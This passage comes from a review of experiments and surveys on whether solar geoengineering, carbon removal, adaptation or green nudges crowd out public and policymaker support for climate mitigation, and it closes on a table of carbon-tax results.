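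A US study has a similar weakness. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 adults how they would vote on a national carbon tax of 15 dollars a ton, which would cost the average person about 10 dollars a month. Support was 68.7 percent among those who had first read about solar geoengineering and 65.5 percent among those who had not. The 3.2-percentage-point gap was not significant (p = 0.172, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17 percent of the time), but after adjustment it was 3.5 points and significant (p = 0.040).

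The adjustment included how effective people thought the tax would be and how much they thought it would hurt their local economy, which they were asked after reading the text and voting. But adjusting hardly moved the estimate and mainly changed its precision. The raw data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 8. They are evidence against substantial crowding out but do not establish crowding in.

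Cherry and colleagues found a clearer rise among people with egalitarian values, from 79.8 to 86.1 percent, and none among people who favoured social hierarchy. But the control group read nothing in place of the geoengineering text, and Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of reading an extra text.

### Real donations and a hidden purpose

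People who know that a study is about climate change may give the answers they think the researchers want, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo advertised their experiment as a study of current topics. In March 2022 they recruited 2,500 US adults through an online panel and kept the 2,284 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Everyone read three short texts in random order. One was about abortion and another was about gene editing. The other was about solar geoengineering for some participants, ordinary mitigation for others and racism for the rest. The geoengineering text described risks and benefits, and began with the same paragraph on climate change as the mitigation text.

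Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about what they had read. They could keep the money or give it to a charity working on climate change, global poverty or the long-term future of humanity. They could also click on links to real petitions about climate change, abortion or the rules of the US Senate. Finally, they stated their views on several policies, including a carbon tax, and their plans for the next year, including whether they would reduce their own emissions. The other topics kept participants from guessing which answers mattered.

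| Outcome | Geoengineering text | Mitigation text | Racism text | Size of effect the equivalence tests ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% | 5 percentage points |
| Average gift to the climate charity | 3.40 pence | 3.32 pence | 3.16 pence | 1.3 pence |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 6 percentage points |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 | 0.21 points |
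| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 | 0.20 points |

The last column gives the limits, in either direction, for the comparison between the geoengineering and racism texts. They are about 0.15 standard deviations, but whether that is small in practice depends on the outcome. Only about 15 percent of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. The 95 percent confidence interval excludes a fall that large, running from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. Support for the carbon tax came closest to showing crowding out. It fell by 0.08 points after adjustment, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01.

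The comparison with the mitigation text showed a significant difference on one outcome. People who read about geoengineering were less inclined to reduce their own emissions than people who read about ordinary mitigation, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had not planned this analysis, and they do not count the difference as moral hazard, because the geoengineering group scored about the same as the group that read about racism. Their interpretation is that the mitigation text raised intentions to reduce emissions and the geoengineering text did not change them.

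This interpretation fits the figures, but the relevant comparison depends on the decision. The comparison with the racism text can reassure a newspaper deciding whether to mention geoengineering at all. The mitigation text is the better comparison for an environmental group with space for only one message.

### Advertisements on Facebook

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), Merk and Wagner studied people who did not know they were taking part in research. They paid for Facebook advertisements from a large US environmental organisation and counted how many users responded. Three experiments reached about 340,000 users, and each user saw only one version of an advertisement. In the first experiment, 171,607 users saw an advertisement in June 2018, and 3,229 of them "liked" the organisation's page, an action that their Facebook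 friends could see.

In one version of the advertisement, Merk and Wagner asked whether solar geoengineering could help address climate change and invited users to join in promoting "sensible policy". In the matching control, they asked the same question about clean technology. They made similar pairs that called for "rational" policy or presented a technological fix, and found no significant difference within any of these pairs.

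Merk and Wagner did find differences when the advertisement attacked its opponents. Both versions used an image that presented Republican climate policy as the work of "madmen". The control text accused Big Oil of making excuses against climate action, while the other text called solar geoengineering Big Oil's latest excuse. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning geoengineering raised the response rate by 0.61 percentage points for conservatives and lowered it by 0.74 points for liberals. Merk and Wagner attribute this gap to the control advertisement, whose direct attack on Big Oil attracted liberals and put off conservatives. They say that mentioning geoengineering weakened both reactions.

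Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) quotes Wagner's summary that "sensible descriptions" produce neither moral hazard nor its opposite. The second experiment fits that summary less well. In 2019, about 91,000 users interested in the environment saw an advertisement inviting them to sign up for the organisation's newsletter. The control version argued for cutting emissions. The other versions described carbon removal or solar geoengineering, either as a distraction from emissions cuts or as a way to limit climate change without them.

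| Advertisement | Liberals who signed up | Moderates who signed up | Conservatives who signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal as a distraction | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal as a substitute | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering as a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering as a substitute | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

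Every version that mentioned geoengineering or carbon removal attracted fewer sign-ups than the plain message about emissions. Among liberals, the sign-up rate fell by 36 to 57 percent, and all four differences were significant. It fell furthest after the advertisement that told users not to let solar geoengineering distract them. Among moderates, the evidence of a drop was strong for carbon removal and weaker for solar geoengineering. None of the differences among conservatives was significant. Merk and Wagner describe this result as crowding out engagement with climate action.

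It is less clear whether anyone's support for mitigation fell. A user who scrolls past an advertisement about an unfamiliar technology may care about emissions as much as before. The "substitute" versions also asked people to support work on geoengineering or carbon removal, so a low response could even reflect support for mitigation. The sign-ups are better evidence about recruitment. A message only about cutting emissions did better than messages that included another remedy.

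The third experiment used nearly the same texts but asked roughly 82,000 users for a "like" instead. The advertisement that called solar geoengineering a distraction did better than the plain message among moderates, at 3.56 versus 2.55 percent. The one that presented carbon removal as a substitute did worse among both liberals and conservatives. Merk and Wagner caution against reading much into any single difference, because the campaigns' results conflict.

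Facebook also partly determined who saw each advertisement, so the comparison is weaker than if users had been assigned at random. Most of Merk and Wagner's target groups excluded users interested in geoengineering or in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about secret spraying from aircraft. Otherwise Facebook might have shown the geoengineering advertisements mainly to those users. Merk and Wagner also set separate budgets for users with different political leanings, but Facebook may still have favored some users over others within those groups.

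### More alarm, but no more support

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago tested whether solar geoengineering alarms people and whether that alarm changes their views on policy. They first explained global warming to 2,509 US residents. Then they randomly assigned each person to read nothing more, a message on the importance of cutting emissions, a balanced message on solar geoengineering, or both messages. They could then test each message separately and see whether one changed the effect of the other.

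The geoengineering message did alarm people. They agreed more strongly, by 0.195 standard deviations, that without emissions cuts now, the world would probably have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences. They also became less confident, by 0.144 standard deviations, that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. The geoengineering message had a larger effect on this belief than the message about cutting emissions did. General worry about warming rose by only 0.036 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant.

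Support for mitigation hardly changed. The researchers averaged people's views on eight policies, including a carbon tax, an international treaty and stricter fuel-efficiency standards. All the estimated effects were positive, small and not significant. People who read both messages scored 0.053 standard deviations higher than people who read neither, and the reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to +0.12. This makes substantial crowding out unlikely, at least when the two messages appear together. The researchers adjusted only for answers that people gave before reading the messages, which improved precision and avoided the problem that affects the German offset study and the carbon tax study.

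The message lowered the average reader's confidence in a technological fix, so there is little sign that reassurance (risk compensation) cancelled out alarm (a clarion call). A simpler explanation is that people became somewhat more pessimistic without changing their minds about policy. Merk et al. found something similar in Germany, where 42 percent of those who read about geoengineering said they were more alarmed about climate change and 3 percent said less. Greater alarm did not explain the offset purchases there either, because people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets.

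The geoengineering message may have had a stronger effect on people who were initially unconcerned about warming. It raised their support for mitigation by about 0.12 standard deviations, though the difference from everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimated effect on liberals was slightly negative. People who already support nearly every climate policy have little room to move up the scale, which may explain part of this difference. Cherry and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the increase among egalitarians, so neither result is a good guide to which audience will respond.

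In *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, Scott-Buechler (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 US adults. They generally expected laws that promote carbon removal to reduce the country's use of fossil fuels and increase its use of renewable energy. Support for such laws fell when a fossil fuel company endorsed them and rose when an environmental organisation did. Scott-Buechler concludes that if political elites are subject to moral hazard, the public shows little awareness of it. However, the public may be wrong about what such laws would do, and voters who expect them to reduce fossil fuel use may see no need to demand separate cuts.

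### Why the results disagree

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo think that careful designs tend to find no effect. They checked whether each of five earlier studies concealed its purpose, had a control text about climate change and measured behaviour. Two studies, including Fairbrother's, had two of these features and found no moral hazard among ordinary participants. The other three had fewer and found effects in one direction or the other. Five studies are too few to establish this pattern, and more specific explanations could account for most of the results. Raimi and colleagues found the clearest fall with an unusually optimistic text, while the increases that Merk et al. and Cherry and colleagues reported became significant only after an adjustment that can mislead.

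The choice of outcome probably affects the results too. Researchers have measured support for mitigation by offset purchases, tax votes, donations, petition clicks and newsletter sign-ups, but people who do one of these things often do not do another. Among Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's participants, support for a carbon tax correlated only weakly with donating to the climate charity (0.23) and clicking on the climate petition (0.15). A text could therefore affect one outcome without affecting the others. With several outcomes and several political groups in each study, some statistically significant differences will also appear by chance.

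### One short text about an unfamiliar technology

A text of a few paragraphs may be too weak to change anyone's views on climate policy. In the Chicago experiment, even the message that argued for cutting emissions did not significantly raise support for cutting them. Finding that a geoengineering text does not change that support either is therefore weaker evidence against moral hazard than it seems. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their own text may have been too subtle, since they had hidden it among other topics.

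Longer exposure is harder to study. In *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025) surveyed people before and after a six-week online course. Their results suggest that people who learn more become both more accepting and more critical of carbon removal. But only 29 participants could be matched across the surveys, and they were already interested in climate solutions. The study also focused on views of carbon removal, so it provides little evidence about whether the course affected support for mitigation.

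Most participants in these experiments were hearing about the technology for the first time. In the Chicago experiment, only about 20 percent of people who had not read the geoengineering message knew that some experts see promise in releasing sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared with about 70 percent of those who had read it. Bellamy and colleagues report that familiarity with most forms of carbon removal is also low, and warn that opinions in surveys may therefore change easily. People's first reactions to a strange-sounding idea may not reliably predict how they will feel after years of political argument about it, or once a government has begun to cool the planet.

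The stakes were small as well. Participants risked 30 pence or €10 that the researchers had given them, or they clicked on an advertisement. Nobody had to accept a higher fuel bill or the closure of a local coal plant. People who would give up a few pence regardless of what they had read might still welcome an excuse to avoid a much larger sacrifice.

Some people fear that others will use geoengineering as an excuse to do less about climate change. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) gave each person in a representative British sample one of two arguments, either that geoengineering poses a moral hazard or that it does not. Readers found the moral hazard argument more convincing. This does not show that they would reduce their own efforts, but politicians who share the belief may act on what they expect the public to do.

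Experiments on the public also leave out the entrenched interests discussed earlier. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion often "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

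## Group games with money at stake and a survey of climate negotiators

In message experiments, people read a text about solar geoengineering and respond individually, and their answers don't affect what anyone else gains or loses. But a country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself and shares the benefit with everyone, and it has to consider what other countries will do, including whether one of them will start to cool the planet. Economists reproduce this situation in games in which small groups play for real money. In some of these games, players can use a second remedy or be harmed when someone else uses it, whereas message experiments can only describe one.

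### The disaster game

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, call the basic version the disaster game. Each member of a group starts with some money and decides, without consulting the others, how much to pay into a common fund. If the payments reach a target, everyone keeps what they have left. If the payments fall short, a simulated disaster wipes out everyone's remaining money, and nobody gets their payments back. Paying into the fund represents mitigation.

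Suppose four players have 100 tokens each and the target is 160. If each pays 40, each keeps 60. A player who pays nothing while the others cover the whole target keeps 100, but if nobody pays, all four lose everything.

Andrews, Delton and Kline used these amounts in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), with each token worth one US cent. They recruited players online and added a fifth member, a "policymaker", to each group of four "citizens". The policymaker held 60 tokens, stood to lose them in the disaster and could not pay into the fund. The policymaker decided whether to use geoengineering, which cost nothing and had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of averting the disaster completely. If it failed, the group was no worse off.

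A computer picked the chance of success at random and showed it only to the policymaker. The citizens knew the five possible chances and learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked. Then they chose their payments.

With these amounts, citizens who rely on geoengineering are making a mistake. The five chances of success average 50 percent, so a citizen who pays nothing and counts on the technology can expect 50 tokens. A citizen who pays 40 keeps 60 for certain if three others do the same. Relying on geoengineering would leave a citizen better off only if its chance of success were above 60 percent. The game therefore tests for overconfidence, not for the sensible fall in mitigation that economic models predict when people know that a remedy works well.

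The citizens did not make this mistake, and paid the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues hid the technology's five possible chances of success from half of the citizens, who could then imagine that it was almost sure to work. Other groups played without a policymaker or any mention of geoengineering. Citizens paid about 50 tokens on average in every version, more than the 40 they needed to pay. They paid slightly less in the versions with geoengineering, but Andrews and colleagues think the difference is too small to mean much.

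### Policymakers who expected citizens to pay less

Almost all policymakers (99 percent) used geoengineering when it had a 90 percent chance of success. Only 39 percent used it when the chance was 10 percent, even though it was free and could do no damage. Andrews and colleagues attribute this to moral hazard anticipation, meaning that policymakers withheld the technology because they feared citizens would stop paying if they saw it in use.

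A policymaker with this fear could be reasoning correctly from a false belief. Let g be the chance that geoengineering works, and c the chance that citizens reach the target after the policymaker uses it. The group then survives with probability g + (1 − g)c. Suppose citizens would reach the target 80 percent of the time without geoengineering. If g is 0.1, using it lowers the group's chance of survival if c is below about 78 percent, so a policymaker who expects even a small drop in payments should withhold it. If g is 0.9, the group survives at least 90 percent of the time even if citizens pay nothing.

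The citizens' payments did not fall, so withholding geoengineering could only hurt the group. But policymakers withheld it most often when it was least useful. In the example, withholding a technology with a 10 percent chance of success lowers the group's chance of survival from 82 to 80 percent. The loss would be larger if citizens were less reliable or if policymakers also withheld more promising technologies.

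The book's evidence for the policymakers' fear is the pattern of their choices. But some may have ignored the technology because it would fail nine times in ten, and others may have acted on their own opinions of geoengineering. Andrews and colleagues mention players who used simulated geoengineering and then wrote angry messages about how bad an idea it would be in reality. The "policymakers" were also ordinary people recruited online, with less than a dollar to lose.

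Heyen and Tavoni point out that the game fits research on solar geoengineering better than its use. The citizens had to choose their payments before they knew whether the technology worked, but if a government began to cool the planet, people would probably learn fairly quickly whether it was working. On this reading, the experiment suggests that fear of moral hazard could discourage governments from developing a technology that might later help.

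### Why a risky technology can increase mitigation

Geoengineering in that game had no side effects, so players had no reason to fear it. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) gave players a technology that could hurt them. 120 students at a university in North Carolina played 15 rounds online in groups of three that changed every round. Each student started every round with 100 tokens, and any tokens invested in mitigation reduced the whole group's losses.

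From the sixth round, 57 of the students could also choose a level of solar geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested in mitigation. Geoengineering was free, and the highest level anyone chose applied to all three players. Each player had a different ideal level and lost money if the level was above or below it. The other 63 students never had this option.

In the first five rounds, when everyone played the same game, average investment in mitigation was almost identical in the two sets of students, at 48.1 and 47.7 tokens. In the last ten rounds, students with the geoengineering option invested an average of 41.0 tokens, about a quarter more than the 32.6 invested by those without it. The difference was significant after adjustment (p = 0.029). Investment fell in both sets, as it usually does when people play such games repeatedly. The geoengineering option slowed the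 decline but did not raise mitigation above its starting level.

The students had reason to worry about one another's use of geoengineering. It averaged 78, when about 62 would have been best for the group. The excess was mostly due to the player who wanted the most cooling, a problem economists call free driving. The other two players could not stop it, but they could invest more in mitigation, which left less warming to offset. Cherry and colleagues suggest that this may explain the higher investment.

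A second game added the risk of complete failure. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, put people in groups of four with 200 tokens between them, or 50 each in the simplest version. Each token paid into the fund protected 1 percent of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens protected everything. If the group fell short, any one of the four could use a free technology that would either save all of everyone's remaining tokens or lose them all. Players knew the chance of success before they paid.

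Four players who maximise their own winnings would each pay 10 tokens and keep 40 percent of their remaining 40, or 16. If all four paid 25, each would keep 25. But if nobody paid and someone used a technology with a 90 percent chance of success, each could expect 45. Players who care only about average winnings should therefore abandon mitigation when the technology is that reliable. At a 30 percent chance they could expect only 15, so they should ignore the technology and pay 10 each.

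Of the 104 people who took part, 56 played without the technology and 48 played with it. They earned about 20 dollars on average.

| Chance that the technology works | Average group payment (tokens) | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who used the technology after their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
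| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |

Payments rose by about a fifth when the technology had at most an even chance of success. When players started with unequal sums, the rise came mainly from the richer ones. At a 90 percent chance of success, payments were 16 percent lower than without the technology. That fall was not statistically significant, but only 36 groups played with the 90 percent technology, so the result does not rule out a real effect. Despite the lower payments, a player with the 90 percent technology could expect, going by the averages, to end the round with about 30 tokens, compared with about 24 for a player without it.

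These results are consistent with players fearing reckless partners. Few players used a technology that would probably fail, but one was enough to ruin the group. If each of four players independently has a 6.8 percent chance of using it, the chance that at least one will is about 25 percent. A group could remove this danger by reaching 100 tokens, because nobody could then use the technology. In reality, a government could still cool the planet after the world had met its climate targets, so the game probably exaggerates how much mitigation protects against somebody else's geoengineering.

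People may also contribute more just because a danger is larger. In a game that Andrews ran with John Barry Ryan, groups of four students learned how much they would each lose in a disaster but not how much preventing it would cost. When the loss was larger, students paid more and guessed that prevention cost more, although they had been told that the two amounts were unrelated. Andrews and colleagues conclude that frightening messages could backfire if people come to think that prevention is unaffordable. In this game, though, higher guesses went with higher payments.

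### The effect of a better remedy

The 2023 results suggest that the effect on mitigation depends on how good the technology is. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, tested this more directly by varying how much solar geoengineering reduced climate damage and how certain its effects were. Players generally contributed more to mitigation when the technology was available, but their contributions fell significantly as it became more effective and less uncertain.

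These two findings are compatible. A poor technology can push mitigation well above its usual level, and a better one can bring it part of the way back down. Payments in the 2023 game also fell, from about 95 tokens with the least reliable technology to 65 with the most reliable, but there the most reliable technology brought average payments below what they were with no technology.

In the 2026 game, players who stood to gain most from solar geoengineering tended to contribute less to mitigation, while those it could harm contributed more, to reduce the role the technology would play. Economic theory predicts both responses, and they could cancel out in an average over all players.

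The balance between the groups could be very different outside the laboratory. In the 2022 game every player had the same 100 tokens, so an anxious player could make up for a complacent one. Countries' emissions are much less equal. If a country with 30 percent of the world's emissions expected to benefit from geoengineering and cut its own emissions by 10 percentage points less than planned, ten vulnerable countries with 1 percent each would have to cut theirs by a further 30 percentage points to compensate.

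This makes it harder to assume that the reassuring results will hold in the future. Nearly all the message experiments described solar geoengineering as it is now, with uncertain benefits and serious risks. Research is supposed to reduce that uncertainty, and if it also made the technology more effective, the 2026 results suggest that people would have less reason to make extra cuts. But research could also reveal new dangers. In the 2022 game, the technology's effects were certain, yet mitigation was still higher when it was available, perhaps because it could not prevent all losses and one player could easily use too much.

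### Lobbies, parties and long delays

In most of these games, each player stands for a whole country and answers to nobody. Heyen and Tavoni describe a few games that add some domestic politics, though without solar geoengineering. In one by Martin Kocher and colleagues, three groups of three each elected a leader who set every member's contribution, and contributions were higher than when people decided for themselves. In another, by İriş and colleagues, four teams elected delegates to contribute on their behalf. Delegates whose teammates pressured them contributed less, because they gave more weight to the less generous of two suggestions. As of 2024, Heyen and Tavoni knew of no game about solar geoengineering or similar technologies that included elected delegates or lobbying.

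Lobbying matters because some groups lose from prevention. A coal company may lose its business if the world meets its climate targets, and an incumbent party may prefer a weak treaty if that helps it stand out from its rival. In the disaster game, however, everybody gains if the group reaches the target, and no player in the games with geoengineering has an interest in letting mitigation fail.

Players also treat the danger as real because it is part of the rules. Some participants in the study by Andrews and colleagues called climate change a farce in their comments, yet they played like everyone else. In politics, someone who doubts the danger is unlikely to pay to prevent it. The games may therefore make people look more cooperative than they would be as voters.

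The time scale of climate policy is also hard to reproduce in a game. The sessions in the Cherry games lasted about an hour, and players collected their money soon afterwards. Emissions cuts bring most of their benefits after the politicians who made them have left office. Andrews and colleagues ran games in which players could restrain themselves to protect a later group, and many did. But those players gave up small sums once, while a government has to defend an expensive policy through several elections.

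### What climate negotiators expect

Delegates to the United Nations climate conferences know these political pressures at first hand. For *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, Cherry and three co-authors (2024) emailed 22,760 people who had registered for the conferences in Glasgow in 2021 and Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022. Some were official country representatives and others were observers, for example from environmental organisations. Of those whose invitations did not bounce, 871 people (4.4 percent) took part, and 622 answered every question. People with strong opinions on solar geoengineering may have been more likely to reply.

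The questionnaire briefly described releasing particles into the stratosphere, then asked delegates whether they supported public funding for research, use of the technology in a climate emergency and formal discussion of it in the UN negotiations. Among official country representatives, 54 percent supported research, 45 percent supported emergency use and 50 percent wanted the topic in the negotiations. Support among observers was lower, at 36, 28 and 31 percent respectively.

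The delegates were more pessimistic about the effects of including solar geoengineering in negotiations. The largest group, 46 percent, expected this to make the world less likely to meet the emissions targets of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and 45 percent thought it would make innovative ways of cutting emissions less likely. Delegates from the richer Global North were less likely than those from the Global South to think it would help meet the targets.

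These answers are about putting the technology on the agenda, not about having it. Some delegates may have expected governments to treat the technology as a substitute for emissions cuts. Others may have thought a bitter new argument would use up negotiating time, and 66 percent did expect more conflict between countries. The survey did not separate these reasons.

Another question addressed moral hazard more directly. Of the delegates who opposed using the technology in a climate emergency, 68 percent gave as a reason that it would crowd out mitigation. Of those who supported using it, 61 percent thought it would buy time to reduce emissions.

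Negotiators may be wrong about this, as the policymakers in the 2022 disaster game were. Cherry and co-authors acknowledge that the delegates' answers are speculative, since nobody has yet used the technology on a large scale. But the citizens in the disaster game were not governments, and delegates have watched governments look for ways out of their promises. The delegates could therefore be right to be pessimistic about governments, even though the citizens in the game kept up their payments.

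If the negotiators are wrong about moral hazard, their mistake could still affect policy, because they help decide what governments discuss. In the disaster game, fear of moral hazard could only do harm, because geoengineering was free and had no side effects. The negotiators, however, are judging a technology that 81 percent of the opponents of its emergency use also consider too risky. They could be wrong about its effect on emissions cuts and still have good reason to oppose it.

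## Experiments on adaptation and other easier remedies

People are more familiar with flood walls and energy-saving light bulbs than with solar geoengineering, so experiments on these remedies depend less on first impressions. Reading about adaptation has generally not lowered support for mitigation. But in several other experiments, support for a carbon tax fell when people could choose an easier measure or had just listed the steps they already took to save energy.

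### Preference and displacement

Suppose 70 percent of voters favour a sea wall and 50 percent favour a carbon tax. These voters prefer adaptation, but the wall may not have reduced support for the tax. It would have displaced support if, say, 60 percent would have favoured the tax had nobody proposed the wall. This could happen even if the wall were the less popular of the two. A survey that asks everyone about both measures can reveal a preference, but to detect displacement, researchers also need a comparable group that has not heard of the wall or cannot choose it.

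Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Participants answered questions about adaptation, then matching questions about mitigation. The adaptation questions were randomly assigned either to mention only extreme weather or to blame it on human-induced climate change. Republicans favoured adaptation over mitigation in their beliefs and policy views, though not in what they planned to do themselves, and the gap was wider when the questions left out climate change. The published version, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (2026), adds a second experiment with the same result for Republicans, while Democrats preferred mitigation.

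Bayes and colleagues warn that presenting adaptation only as a response to extreme weather could draw attention away from longer-term problems. Their first experiment cannot show whether it does, because every participant rated adaptation before mitigation and no group rated mitigation alone for comparison. People can also prefer one remedy without opposing the other. In *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe*, Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 27,910 people in nine countries and found support for both.

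*Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024) reports a German experiment from November 2023 in which 2,182 adults each divided 10 euros between mitigation and adaptation within Germany. The researchers carried out a random tenth of these decisions as real donations. Before deciding, most participants read a forecast of heatwaves, floods and droughts.

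| Forecast of extreme weather | Average amount given to mitigation |
|---|---|
| Slight increase in Germany this decade | €5.77 |
| Drastic increase in Germany this decade | €5.33 |
| Slight increase worldwide by 2100 | €5.51 |
| Drastic increase worldwide by 2100 | €5.87 |
| No forecast | €5.30 |

Compared with the mild forecasts, the drastic forecast for Germany moved 0.43 euros towards adaptation, and the drastic forecast for the world moved 0.36 euros towards mitigation. The second effect was no longer clearly significant once Heckenhahn and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check. The researchers conclude that campaigns stressing nearby damage may push people towards adaptation and away from mitigation.

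The experiment cannot establish that, because participants had to spend all 10 euros, so any extra money for adaptation had to come from mitigation. Suppose someone would freely give 5 euros to each cause but, after an alarming forecast, would give 7 to mitigation and 9 to adaptation. This person now supports mitigation more strongly, but splitting 10 euros in the same proportion would give it only about 4.40. The group that read no forecast also gave mitigation about as much as the group that read that Germany faced drastic damage soon, although the no-forecast group had only 188 members and differed somewhat from the others in age and gender. The forced choice is a reasonable model of a ministry with a fixed climate budget, but a poor guide to whether voters who worry about local floods will turn against a carbon tax.

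### Support for mitigation after a message about adaptation

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested for displacement with a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented the technology as a way to improve efficiency, another as a way to cut emissions and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than those who read either of the other versions. They were also more willing to subsidise the technology, but someone could support that subsidy to protect harvests without caring about emissions.

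The result did not replicate in the researchers' second experiment, which concerned air conditioning in municipal buildings. An effect in one subgroup of one of two experiments is weak evidence that adaptation messages help mitigation, but there was no sign in either experiment that they harm it.

*Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation* (Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh, 2016) describes a British experiment from the summer of 2014 that reached a similar result with a broader set of questions. The researchers had 800 adults read about either mitigation or adaptation, presented as a task for either individuals or the government. They then measured six attitudes, including support for mitigation policies and willingness to cut one's own emissions, and also asked people directly whether they would care less about mitigation if the government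 took steps to adapt. On average, the adaptation and mitigation texts led to similar answers on all six attitudes.

People who had worried little about climate change were more willing to act, and more supportive of mitigation policies, if they had read about adaptation rather than mitigation. Highly concerned people tended to respond better to the mitigation text. Nobody read a neutral text, so it is unclear whether the adaptation text encouraged the unconcerned or the mitigation text discouraged them. Howell and colleagues favour the second explanation, because people who dislike regulation may play down a danger that seems to call for it. They describe these differences as weak compared with the effect of prior concern.

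Adaptation also costs money, and hearing about the cost could make mitigation look like better value. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans an article about a proposed gasoline tax. As they explain in The Conversation, one group read that extreme weather would raise electricity bills, another that it would raise them by $500 a year, and a third that it would raise both food and electricity costs. The control group read only that inaction could bring an "environmental catastrophe". Information about costs raised support for the tax slightly, and the $500 figure had a larger effect.

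These readers learned about an expense that mitigation might spare them, not about a remedy that could make mitigation unnecessary. The two-remedy model described earlier predicts less mitigation when the second remedy is free and effective, so a rise in support when adaptation looks expensive does not contradict it. The experiment still suggests that campaigners can discuss the costs of adaptation without losing support for a fuel tax.

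### Norwegian farmers

Farmers produce emissions and also have to adapt to the weather, so they face choices about both mitigation and adaptation. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers in early 2023. Some watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version presented cover crops as a way to reduce agriculture's effect on the climate, and the other as a way to make a farm more resilient. The control group watched no video.

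The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions on a scale from 1 to 7. In the control group, 54 percent were in favour (a score of 5 or more), compared with 66 percent after the mitigation video and 75 percent after the adaptation video. The average score was significantly higher in the adaptation group (4.92) than in the control group (4.47). Farmers who saw the adaptation video were also more concerned about local effects of climate change, which suggests that the video made the danger more vivid, an effect researchers call risk salience. This resembles the clarion call effect, except that the remedy here is not drastic.

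However, the two groups may have differed before anyone watched a video. On a similar question earlier in the survey, the adaptation group averaged 4.8 and the control group 4.5. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was about two-thirds as large as the difference after the videos, and the main estimate does not adjust for it. Only 369 of the 513 farmers gave the answers needed for the main analysis. The experiment gives little reason to fear that adaptation displaces mitigation, but its evidence that adaptation encourages mitigation is weaker than it looks from the percentages alone.

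Byfuglien and colleagues also checked which farmers later applied for a government subsidy for planting cover crops. The short videos made little difference. In the control group, 15.4 percent of farmers applied, compared with 16.8 percent after the mitigation video and 15.6 percent after the adaptation video. About half of the farmers had said they intended to apply. Because cover crops both store carbon and protect the farm, application rates could not have shown a shift from mitigation to adaptation.

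The earlier studies that Byfuglien and colleagues review also contain more null results and increases in support for mitigation than decreases. Evans and colleagues found in 2014 that people who had answered questions about rising seas and local adaptation were more willing to cut their own emissions. In two of the five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran across four countries, focusing first on adaptation improved attitudes to mitigation.

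### A green default and a carbon tax

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. The easy measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people towards an option without forbidding the others. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan by default and let them opt out. The costly measure was a $40-a-ton carbon tax.

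In the simplest design, everyone read about both policies and imagined being a policymaker. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, while the other half could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither. In later experiments, some people decided whether to introduce the tax before they learned about the default, and others decided about the default first.

| Participants and comparison | Support for tax when offered alone or first | Support for tax with the default offered too, or first |
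|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | 70% | 55% |
| 800 adults, brief description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, higher living costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 adults, green energy default | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, retirement savings default | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 adults, half of them asked about climate | 61% | 43% |
| 641 public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| 757 adults in the final experiment | 70% | 60% |

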